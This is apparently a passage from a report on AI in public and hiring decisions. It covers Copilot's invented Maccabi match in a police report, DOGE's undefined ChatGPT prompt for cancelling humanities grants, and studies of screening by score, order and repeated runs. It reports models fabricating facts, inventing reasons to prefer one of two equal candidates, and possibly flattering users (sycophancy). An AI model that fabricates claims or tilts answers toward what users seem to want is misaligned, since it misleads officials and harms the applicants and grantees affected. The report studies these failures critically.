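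The group decided on the ban on October 16, after two oral briefings and a letter from the police. After public criticism, the chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing so that the group could reconsider the ban on October 24. In their report, the police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on November 9, 2023. No such match took place, and West Ham played the Greek team Olympiacos that day, as Gizmodo reported.

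Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, and his team reviewed about 200 documents and conducted 20 interviews. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) listed eight inaccuracies in the written report.

| Claim in the police report | Cooke's finding |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave the number as 1,200 |
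| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver |
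| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The invented match was the easiest of these claims to disprove and probably one of the least important. The police did not claim there was any disorder at the match, whereas most of the other claims made the fans seem more dangerous. It also appeared only in the written report, eight days after the group decided on the ban. However, Cooke thought the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban, and the match was part of the evidence for the second meeting, after which the ban remained in place.

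The IOPC, the police misconduct watchdog for England and Wales, says the October 24 briefing underpinned the ban (IOPC, 2026). Given the dates, the briefing can have underpinned only the decision to keep the ban.

Besides the invented match, some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Microsoft Copilot query, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). The police letter of October 10, six days before the ban, already contained some material from an AI search. The committee of MPs does not identify which claims came from Copilot, but events in Amsterdam were the main reason the police changed their plans and recommended a ban. False claims from Copilot may therefore have influenced the original decision, even though the invented match almost certainly did not.

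People made some of the errors without AI. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, later called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told the inspectors they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a different match, in Paris. Both Cooke and the Home Affairs Committee concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's judgment of the fans. The force had also prepared the report without its intelligence commander, and some of the report's contents had not gone through the intelligence unit.

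It took MPs several weeks to learn where the match had come from. On December 1, Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee that it was the result of "social media scraping". On January 6 he said the force did not use AI and that the information came from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this, saying the source was Copilot. The committee found that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about the unauthorised use of Copilot, but it criticised him for not finding out.

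According to Gizmodo, Microsoft said it could not reproduce the error. Copilot can search the web, so it may have misread or combined pages, and retrieval alone might not have prevented the mistake. Determining whether it did would require the original query, the answer and any pages Copilot retrieved. Requiring a link to a match report for every past match would have exposed the error either way.

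West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work. In September 2026 the inspectorate published its full report, summarised in Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate recommended strict quality checks on any intelligence that police produce with AI, and guidance that members of safety advisory groups should declare their use of AI and always have a person verify the results. The IOPC is investigating Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings.

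A declaration would have shown the advisory group which claims to distrust, but only if the staff member had admitted to using Copilot. A rule requiring a source for every factual claim doesn't depend on that admission, and it would also have applied to the 5,000 officers.

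## Undefined criteria in the prompt

A pipeline can produce arbitrary decisions even from a complete and accurate file if nobody has defined what the model should look for.

### How a question becomes the rule

Organisations usually write a rule before they apply it. A grant agency, for example, publishes its criteria, its lawyers check them against the statute, and its staff learn from hard cases how to interpret them. An official with a chatbot can skip these steps by typing a question and running it on a thousand files. If the answers decide what happens to the files, the question serves as the rule, even if the official thought of it as a search.

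An undefined term in the prompt leaves the model to decide part of the rule. If the criterion is that a project "promotes sustainability", some readers would count only environmental projects, while others would count any project with a secure long-term budget. The model may apply one reading to one file and the other to the next, and the organisation doesn't find out which reading it used.

Human officials who work with vague terms, such as "reasonable" or "merit", can ask a supervisor what a term means, compare notes on hard cases and explain later how they understood it. A model that receives each file in a separate request has no access to how it interpreted a term in earlier files unless the software supplies that information. A capable model will usually still do well with a common word that has a settled meaning. The risk is greatest with terms whose meaning people dispute, such as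 "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), which was one of the most disputed terms in United States politics in 2025.

### The humanities grants

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to support scholarship, archives, museums and public programmes. In early April 2025, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Like DOGE's contracts tool at Veterans Affairs, the process relied on an undefined term. In her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* of May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

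An executive order of January 20, 2025, told agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed and to identify grantees with funding to "provide or advance" DEI programmes. NEH staff went through the awards made since January 2021 and rated each one high, medium, low or "N/A" for promoting DEI or the other subjects that the president's orders targeted. On March 12 two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders, who sent them the ratings the next day. Neither man had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration.

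Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those marked N/A. The American Council of Learned Societies, an association of scholarly organisations that sued over the cancellations, counted 1,162 of these grants in *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). For each one, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description from the NEH's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to reply factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

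Fox pasted ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the termination lists, in a column headed "DEI Rationale". Nobody told Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, where they had come from. On April 1 McDonald asked Fox to spare every grant whose rationale showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Lawyers later questioned McDonald under oath about some of the rationales, and he agreed that several gave no good reason to call the grant DEI.

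The combined list marked 1,057 grants as DEI. That figure is easy to mistake for the number ChatGPT picked out, but it includes the grants that NEH staff had already flagged. The American Council of Learned Societies also counted about 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. If those 400 were ChatGPT's "No" answers, the rest follows:

"Yes" answers from ChatGPT: 1,162 − 400 ≈ 760, or about 65%

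Grants flagged by staff: 1,057 − 760 ≈ 300

On this estimate, ChatGPT found a link to DEI in about two-thirds of the grants where the agency's own staff had found none.

Most grants were cancelled even when ChatGPT answered "No". DOGE presumed that the 400 or so grants not marked as DEI were wasteful, and it let McDonald propose exceptions only for those about the American Revolution and those whose cancellation would reflect badly on the administration. About 40 of them, or one in ten, survived. The 760 grants marked as DEI were not eligible for exceptions. If ChatGPT had answered "No" to all of these and a tenth had survived too, only about 76 more grants would have kept their funding. The prompt probably had more influence on the reasons DOGE recorded than on how many grants it cancelled.

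### Two answers and three meanings

One grant marked as DEI was for recovering ancient writings attributed to Moses that are not in the Hebrew Bible, such as the Book of Jubilees. The highly technical work used multispectral imaging, which photographs a page at many wavelengths to bring out faded ink. According to its description, the project would give insight into "Jewish thought from two thousand years ago", and ChatGPT based its one-sentence rationale on that link to Jewish thought.

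Another grant, "How the City Became Plastic", was for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explained that the industry had influenced municipal officials, and added "#DEI". Nothing in the explanation concerns diversity, equity or inclusion. The answer was also about 175 characters long, well over the limit, and no software rejected it.

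The Moses answer is wrong only under some definitions of DEI, although McMahon treats both answers as misclassifications and most readers would agree with her. Fox testified that he would count as DEI any grant about a specific minority group, whether defined by ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion.

| Reading of "DEI" | Moses manuscripts | Plastics history |
|---|---|---|
| NEH staff: the grant promotes DEI | No | No |
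| Fox: the grant is about a specific minority group | Arguably yes | No |
| ChatGPT: no definition given | Yes | Yes |

Calculating ChatGPT's error rate would require first choosing which of the two human readings to score it against. The plastics answer is an error under either reading, but many of the other answers would be right under one reading and wrong under the other.

ChatGPT's reading of the criterion also seems to have varied. It answered "Yes" for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans and "No" for a programme in which veterans and the public in West Texas would read war literature. Those two answers are close to Fox's definition. But it also answered "Yes" for restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because the work would celebrate the culture of the period, and for a museum of ornamental metalwork, because it promoted "inclusivity in the field". These answers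 fit a much looser definition, under which almost any cultural or educational work counts.

### What "at all" does to the answers

The executive order covered funding to "provide or advance" DEI programmes, and NEH staff had rated whether grants promoted DEI. Fox's question covered any connection to DEI. One suggestive word in a description can therefore justify a "Yes", and "No" is correct only if there is no connection under any reading. Most humanities projects study people and cultures, so they have difficulty meeting that condition. The law that created the NEH even directs it to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American heritage.

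The missing definition makes this worse. Suppose DEI has four plausible meanings: selecting people partly by race or sex, training staff in diversity policy, studying minority groups, and opening collections to a wider public. Suppose also that each meaning fits 20% of the grants, independently of the others. A question about any one of them would produce "Yes" for 20% of the grants. A question that a link to any of the four can satisfy would produce it for

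1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

In reality the meanings overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but adding meanings can never lower the share.

The reply format probably contributed as well. A language model produces text in order, so if it must begin with "Yes." or "No.", it picks an answer before it writes the explanation, unless it first works through the question in text that the user doesn't see. The explanation then tends to support that answer. A 120-character reply has room to name a link to DEI but not to weigh how strong it is. Fox also didn't include an option for saying that a description was too short to judge.

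### The judge's conjecture

McMahon suggested a further cause, writing that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them. She pointed to the poor quality of the rationales but cited no test of this conjecture, and her decision doesn't depend on it.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, makes the idea plausible. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. The paper traced this partly to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer replies that match their own views. In late April 2025, a few weeks after the cancellations, OpenAI withdrew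 an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

But users in those experiments revealed what they thought, while Fox gave no opinion on any grant and asked for a factual reply. The model could have inferred his wishes from repetition only if it had access to his earlier requests. It would have had that access in a single long conversation, but normally not if he started a new one for each description, and the ruling doesn't establish which he did. The 400 or so "No" answers also show that ChatGPT didn't agree every time. The words "at all" and the missing definition could account for most of the pattern without any sycophancy.

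Researchers could help separate these explanations by sending a model the same descriptions with Fox's wording, with a neutral question, and with a note that the user hopes to keep the grants. A sharp drop in "Yes" answers after the note would support McMahon's suggestion. They could use DOGE's review spreadsheet, which the American Council of Learned Societies (2026) has made public, though a current model may behave differently from the one Fox used.

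### The ruling of May 2026

The lawsuit made the wording of the prompt public. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the government resisted searching DOGE's records until McMahon ordered it to in December 2025. It then produced about 3,700 more documents, and the plaintiffs questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath.

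McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial, on three grounds. The government had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants because of the viewpoints it saw in them and their association with the Biden administration. It had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected traits to choose grants. And DOGE had no legal authority to cancel NEH grants, because Congress had given it no role in them.

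The undefined term is most directly relevant to equal protection. Fox hadn't told ChatGPT how to treat race or religion, and McMahon found hundreds of rationales that rested solely on the group a project concerned. One classified a documentary about the Colfax Massacre as DEI because the massacre, in which white attackers killed Black citizens in Louisiana in 1873, had affected Black civil rights. A clearer prompt might not have changed that result, since Fox testified that he agreed with it.

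The government attributed any such classification to ChatGPT. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers, and the government could not identify any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. Her finding concerns the government's constitutional duties, while private employers and banks are subject to other laws.

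The accuracy of ChatGPT's answers did not decide the case. McMahon accepted that many of the labels were wrong, but wrote, "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct." Once a grant had the label, DOGE marked it for cancellation. Cancelling grants for their disfavoured viewpoints would have violated the First Amendment even if every label had been correct. DOGE also lacked the authority to cancel the grants, and would have lacked it even if Fox had read every application himself.

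McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful and without legal effect. She permanently barred the government from enforcing them or cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. She also ordered it to withdraw the notices and inform every affected grantee, but did not order the government to pay the grants immediately. Grantees who want to enforce payment may have to bring a separate claim in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government.

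The government appealed to the Second Circuit on July 6, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which reports the appeal, listed the case as ongoing in late August. The government had argued before McMahon that the whole dispute belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. If the appeals judges accept that argument, they could overturn her ruling without considering how DOGE used ChatGPT.

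### The prompt rewritten

A better prompt would break the question into parts, define each one and require evidence. For example:

> Read the attached grant application. Answer each question with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".
>
> 1. Does the grant pay for diversity training? Count only courses or workshops that teach people how to carry out a diversity, equity or inclusion policy.
> 2. Does the grant pay for a programme that selects staff or participants partly by race, ethnicity, religion or sex?
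> 3. Does the grant pay an organisation to write or run its own diversity policy?
>
> For every "yes", copy the sentence that proves it, word for word. Answer "no" only if the application explains the relevant spending or selection and it does not fit the definition. Otherwise answer "cannot tell".
>
> Do not count the subject of the research, or a word such as "inclusive" or "diverse" on its own, as evidence.
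>
> Do not give an overall verdict.

These definitions are examples, and officials could choose wider or narrower ones. A written policy would then set what happens after each answer. For example, every "yes" might go to a programme officer with the quotation, and staff might have to find the missing information for every "cannot tell".

A model that followed these instructions would have nothing to quote for the plastics history and no reason to answer "yes" for an application to photograph old manuscripts. The two veterans' projects would get the same answers unless their applications described different ways of choosing participants. If Fox had supplied only the short descriptions, the model would often have answered "cannot tell" to question 2, and he would have seen that he needed the applications. Ordinary software could also confirm that each quotation appears in the application, but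 a person would still have to judge whether it justifies the answer.

Changing only the model would fix less than changing the prompt. A newer model would probably not label a history of plastics as DEI, but it could not settle whether to apply the NEH staff's meaning of DEI or Fox's, because that is a policy choice.

The definitions need testing before anyone relies on them. Two people who know the subject could apply them separately to the same 30 applications, and every disagreement would show where the wording is unclear. How reliably a given model completes the checklist needs a separate test.

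None of this would have made the cancellations lawful. DOGE would still have lacked authority over the grants, and it could still have cancelled most of the grants that got a "no" on every line, as it did with the 400 that ChatGPT had cleared. A precise definition can also be unlawful. If Fox had written his own definitions into the prompt, ChatGPT would probably have answered more consistently, and the government would have had a written instruction to single out grants about minorities. McDonald or a government lawyer could at least have read that instruction before the termination letters went out.

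## Scores, rankings and repeated runs

The rewritten grants prompt requires a checklist, while Fox's prompt required a single yes or no. The answer format can change who gets selected even when the criteria and files stay the same. The selection can also change by chance, because a model may answer the same prompt differently on another run.

### Six forms of answer

An employer might ask a model about a programmer who applied for a backend job. Roy and colleagues tested six forms the answer could take, and each leaves out something the employer may need.

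| Interface | Example answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Shortlist" | How close the decision was |
| Grade from 1 to 5 | "4" | Differences between applicants with the same grade |
| Score from 0 to 100 | "72" | Which qualifications earned the points, and what counts as a pass |
| Checklist | "SQL: present. Testing: absent." | How much each item should count |
| Pair | "The second applicant is stronger" | Whether either applicant is good enough |
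| Ranked list | "C, A, D, B" | How far apart the applicants are, and whether any is good enough |

If an employer asks a chatbot for a yes-or-no answer about an applicant, the model sets the cut-off. Asking for a score lets the employer set it, and asking for a checklist of qualifications also lets the employer decide how much each one counts. For example, ordinary software could use the checklist to reject applicants without SQL but send those without testing experience to a recruiter.

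### Removing qualifications

For each of the 14 jobs, Roy and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write a résumé that met the requirements, and prepared 14 variants of it. Seven lacked one, two or three required qualifications, and seven added one, two or three preferred ones. Fifteen experts compared originals with variants that differed in a single qualification. About 80% of their 186 judgments matched the intended order, so people would also have missed or disputed some of the changes.

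The table gives the share of jobs in which removing three required qualifications lowered a model's average answer over 20 calls. For yes-or-no answers, a lower average means the model shortlisted the résumé less often.

| Model | Yes or no | 1–5 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

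When only one qualification was missing, the yes-or-no answers changed in 0% to 71% of jobs, depending on the model, and the scores fell in 79% to 100% of them.

The comparison somewhat favours scores. An average score counts as lower even if it drops by only half a point, and random variation alone would lower it in about half the jobs, whereas a yes-or-no answer changes only when the résumé crosses the model's cut-off. The scores still did much better than chance, but an employer that calls the model once per applicant will get less stable scores than a 20-call average.

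The size of the drop also varied. In the study's fitted estimates for the backend job, removing SQL from a résumé lowered its score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B but only about 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Removing automated testing, another requirement, raised the score from DeepSeek-V4-Pro by about 2 points. The three required qualifications had detectably different effects on the score in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model. An employer that considers all its requirements equally important would need to say so in the prompt, or use a checklist and weight the answers itself.

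Grades from 1 to 5 can also lose detail when models give most answers the same grade. In *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had nine models grade sample answers to ten common interview questions, from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". Of 4,600 ratings, 77% were "Leaning Hire", 14% were "Leaning No Hire" and none were "No Hire". The ratings were about as varied as if the models had split them evenly between two grades. But the answers all came from one popular collection of answers meant as good examples, so the models may have had little reason to use the extremes. A fair test would include some very bad answers.

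### Where the cut-off falls

Roy and colleagues looked for the score cut-off that best reproduced each model's yes-or-no decisions. The cut-off was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B.

These figures help explain why MiniMax-M3 always shortlisted the backend résumé, even when it lacked three required qualifications. The average scores, 72.0 with the qualifications and 59.5 without them, are both above 53, so the model's standard for shortlisting was lower than an employer with mandatory requirements would want.

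A score of 65 is above the cut-off for MiniMax-M3 but below the one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an employer can't use one model's cut-off for another. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, even the best cut-off reproduced only about 80% of the model's own decisions, averaging the rates for shortlisted and rejected résumés. These two models' scores and decisions therefore measure partly different things.

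The cut-offs compare each model only with itself, so they can't show whether applicants who score above 73 do the job well.

### What the checklists missed

All four models reliably found preferred qualifications that the researchers had added, but they were much worse at detecting that a required one was missing. MiniMax-M3 caught 26% of the removals and DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught 87%, with the other two in between. A model may infer that someone with three years of backend work must know SQL, even though the résumé no longer mentions it. A human recruiter might infer the same, but the employer may have wanted evidence.

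A different model would help a great deal here. The employer can also reduce the damage with the same model by asking for a checklist instead of a score, because a person can verify each item. A recruiter who reads "SQL: present" can search the résumé for SQL, but she has nothing to look up if she reads only "72".

### The order of the applicants

When Roy and colleagues showed four models two résumés at once, all four picked the stronger one more often if it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With those two models, the stronger résumé won less than half the time when it came first. Because the models could also declare a tie, this figure alone doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the weaker résumé was more likely to win in that order.

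The same thing happened with lists of four, which the researchers presented in all 24 possible orders. The strongest résumé was most likely to win when it was listed last, and its chances fell the closer it was to the top.

Other models may have the opposite preference. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found a small advantage for applicants listed first. An employer therefore has to test the model it uses. It can also run each pair in both orders and accept a winner only if the same applicant wins twice. This takes many calls when the pool is large. Fifty applicants form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, which take 2,450 calls to compare in both orders, whereas scoring each applicant once takes 50.

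Shuffling the list takes fewer resources. If the software always lists applicants alphabetically, the order effect helps or harms the same people every time. Shuffling spreads the effect at random but doesn't remove it.

A résumé's presentation can also change which candidate a model chooses. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this by varying the wording, structure, polish and text-extraction quality of résumés while keeping candidates' qualifications the same. Llama-3.1-8B, which was the best of the tested models at identifying stronger candidates, reversed 29.6% of its pairwise choices. Mistral-7B reversed 41.4%. Both are small models that were already old in 2026, and larger ones may be more consistent.

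### Why identical prompts get different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer, but in practice the answer often varies.

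The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model performs an enormous number of additions for each token.

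*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes changes in the order of additions between runs mainly to batch size, rather than to the common theory that the processor's parallel units finish in an unpredictable order. A server handles requests from several users together, and the number in each batch affects how the hardware divides up the sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so an applicant's result can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment, although nothing in their requests leaks into the applicant's.

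Stored calculations are another source of variation. Every prompt in a screening pipeline starts with the same instructions, so a server can save time by reusing its stored calculations for them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined this reuse with requests sent one at a time, which kept the batch size constant. Reuse changes how many tokens the hardware processes in one pass, which can change the rounding.

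These differences are tiny and usually have no effect. If "yes" has a probability of 0.99, a change in a distant decimal place won't make "no" the more probable token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation across several kinds of hardware and found it negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Borderline applicants are therefore the most likely to be affected. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, small differences have more chances to change the result, because one changed word early on can lead to a different argument.

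Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by making the hardware add numbers in a fixed order. SGLang, a program for running language models, offers this as an optional setting. An employer that runs an open model on its own servers could turn it on, but one that buys access to a commercial model usually can't. The setting would help anyone who later has to reconstruct a decision, but it wouldn't make a borderline decision more accurate, because the applicant would get the same arbitrary answer every time.

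### How often repeated runs agree

Most of the recent measurements come from tasks that resemble screening, such as sorting documents or marking answers. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports two runs in which GPT-5.4 selected records for a literature review under nominally identical conditions. It kept 493 of 1,131 records in the first run and 509 in the second. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, it found 261 in the first run and 262 in the second.

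The two runs disagreed on 94 records, or 8.3%, including 29 that belonged in the review. A manager who saw only each run's totals would conclude that the runs were the same. If the records had been job applicants, 29 qualified people would have passed in one run and failed in the other.

Agreement was similar in other tests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the language model Luna judged 82 pairs of answers and marking criteria twice and gave the same verdict on 71 of them (87%). Jev, a model that returns a probability with each verdict, was more consistent. On one set of exam answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed across five runs. All of these had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6, as expected if rounding causes the changes. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model rated 11,020 pieces of customer feedback three times and gave 81% of them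 the same rating each time. Nearly all the other ratings differed by one point.

A one-point difference between runs is harmless in a customer survey but can decide the outcome for an applicant near a cut-off. Standard reliability statistics can be high even when such differences are common. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 for DeepSeek's marking of short answers, but two runs gave an answer exactly the same mark only 72% of the time. The 0.992 measures the consistency of averaged marks across the whole set, whereas an applicant usually gets a single mark.

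Many of the models in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), most of them old, changed some screening decisions over five rounds even with the temperature set to 0. Zhu and colleagues also used temperature 0, or the lowest setting available. They counted how often a model gave the same grade in every repeat, which was 80% to 100% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 10% to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the design called for 50 repeats with the cheaper models and ten with GPT-5.4. A model that gives its usual grade 99% of the time would give it in all ten repeats about 90% of the time, but in all 50 only about 61% of the time.

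Variation between runs also complicates tests for discrimination. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found a detectable effect of applicants' names in four of its hiring tests, but the effect was only 0.16 to 0.31 times the typical variation between identical calls. Anyone who submits each application only once could easily confuse the two.

### What a majority vote can fix

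Suppose a borderline file passes with probability 0.8 each time the model evaluates it. Two independent runs disagree if one passes it and the other fails it:

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, or 32% of the time.

Two runs can be expected to disagree on a file at most 50% of the time, which happens when the file has an even chance of passing. The 94 disagreements over literature records therefore suggest that chance played some part in at least 188 decisions (94 / 0.5), or about 17% of the total. Most of those records happened to get the same answer twice.

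An employer could run each file three times and go with the majority. The borderline file then passes if it wins all three runs or exactly two:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 ≈ 90%.

Two such votes would disagree about 19% of the time, compared with 32% for single runs. Voting triples the cost, but the employer could save money by voting only on files near the cut-off.

Taking a majority vote across repeated runs makes the model's usual answer more likely, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a qualified applicant passes only 20% of the time because the model undervalues her foreign degree. A majority vote over three runs lowers her chance to about 10%. If the model rejects her every time, more runs change nothing. To find that kind of error, the employer would have to compare the model's decisions with correct ones.

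High agreement between repeated runs can be a sign of trouble. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) describes tests in which groups of up to 50 AI agents, running on two small Llama models, decided real credit applications. Some configurations repeated their decisions fairly consistently because they gave almost every application the same answer. A lender should therefore check that a system can tell strong applications from weak ones before relying on its consistency.

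### When the model changes

A model update can change decisions even if each version is repeatable. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* compared versions of a system for credit decisions. Each frozen version repeated its own score and action in all ten runs, but a new version did not always reproduce the old decision on a past application. A stable overall accuracy figure could conceal these changes.

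Suppose that, in the opening example of 20,000 files, the old and new versions both make correct yes-or-no decisions on 97% of files, so each gets 600 wrong. If they get entirely different files wrong, the update would change 1,200 decisions without changing the accuracy.

Differences between separate models can be larger. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models assessed the same résumés and reached different final judgments on 39% of them. Models from one company can also disagree. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-pro always graded the sample answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire", while GPT-5.4-mini always graded them "Leaning Hire". GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro ranked the ten answers very differently, with a correlation of about 0.3 (1 would mean identical rankings). That correlation is unreliable because GPT-5.4 gave most answers similar grades, so small changes could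 reorder them. Two Gemini models, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.94.

An organisation may not know that an update has happened. Vendors often offer a name that always points to their latest version, and a pipeline that uses it will switch versions without anyone deciding to. The main runs in the Jev study requested "jev-latest" and did not record which version answered, which was logged only in the separate repeatability test.

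An organisation that requests a fixed version of the model avoids unexpected changes until the vendor withdraws that version. Before switching, the organisation can run both versions on the same old files, have someone read every file where the decision changed, and reset the cut-off. If the switch comes during a hiring round, the organisation can also rerun the earlier applications on the new version so that the same standard applies to everyone.

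### Declining to decide

A pipeline that accepts only "yes" or "no" forces the model to decide cases even when it has no good basis for a decision. Letting the model abstain gives it a third option, but it may abstain too often or too rarely.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of artificial résumés, with the option of choosing neither. Some pairs differed by one, two or three qualifications, so one candidate was clearly better. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate about 90% of the time when the difference was one qualification and 99% when it was three. Most models erred mainly by choosing neither candidate, but the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, more often picked the weaker one.

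When both candidates had the same qualifications, the correct response was to abstain. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 99% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. Some models acknowledged that the candidates were equal and then invented a reason to prefer one, such as better formatting. Part of this problem should shrink, because larger models generally did better and newer models have replaced many of those tested. But on real anonymised résumés, the models picked the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average and more often abstained needlessly.

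An employer can also set its own conditions for abstaining. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tested four methods on written answers to interview questions in software engineering, customer support and operations. The possible outcomes for each answer were to advance the candidate, not advance them or defer the decision.

- Scoring only: the model scored the answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria. An average of at least 3 advanced the candidate, 1.5 or less did not, and anything in between led to a deferral.
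- Evidence: the model labelled the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient, and fixed rules turned the labels into a decision.
- Evidence with quotations: software also checked that the model's supporting quotations appeared in the answer.
- Evidence, quotations and stability: this method compared three differently worded versions of the same answer. Unless all three led to the same decision to advance or not advance, it deferred all three.

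The final test used 216 answers. "Coverage" is the share of answers on which a method made a decision, and "disagreement" is the share of those decisions that differed from a reference judgment.

| Method | Coverage | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring only | 71.3% | 1.95% (3 of 154) |
| Evidence | 92.6% | 4.5% (9 of 200) |
| Evidence with quotations | 90.3% | 4.1% (8 of 195) |
| Evidence, quotations and stability | 85.2% | 3.8% (7 of 184) |

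The simplest method had the lowest disagreement, partly because it left more answers undecided. The evidence method made 46 more decisions than the scoring-only method and had six more disagreements. Whether the extra decisions justify the extra disagreements depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much time people have for the undecided cases.

The stability check changed 11 of the model's decisions to deferrals, and 10 of those decisions had agreed with the reference. The 10 came from five sets of three versions in which the model had advanced two versions and deferred the third, so the check deferred all three. A rule that accepted two matching decisions out of three would have kept all 10.

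The check looked more useful in an earlier round. It deferred 26 more answers, 11 of which (42%) had disagreed with the reference, about three times the disagreement rate among all decisions before the check. Instability was some guide to error in that round. The final test had one disagreement in 11, which is too few to tell whether the same was true there.

Only six of the 648 assessments in the final test failed the quotation check. Most of the disagreements involved answers deliberately written with too little information. In six of those cases, the evidence method advanced the candidate but the reference did not.

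All these figures depend on artificial data. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the answers, models from the same family produced most of the reference judgments, and no independent experts checked them. Alsayed therefore treats a disagreement as a difference from the reference, which may be wrong. A real employer would also receive only one version of each answer, so it would have to generate the other two and make sure they meant the same thing.

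Any method that abstains on some cases needs people to decide them. At the rates in Alsayed's final test, the evidence method would leave about 1,500 of 20,000 files undecided, and scoring alone would leave about 5,700. If nobody has time to review those files, the applicants are in effect rejected.

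## Credit risk estimates and their stated reasons

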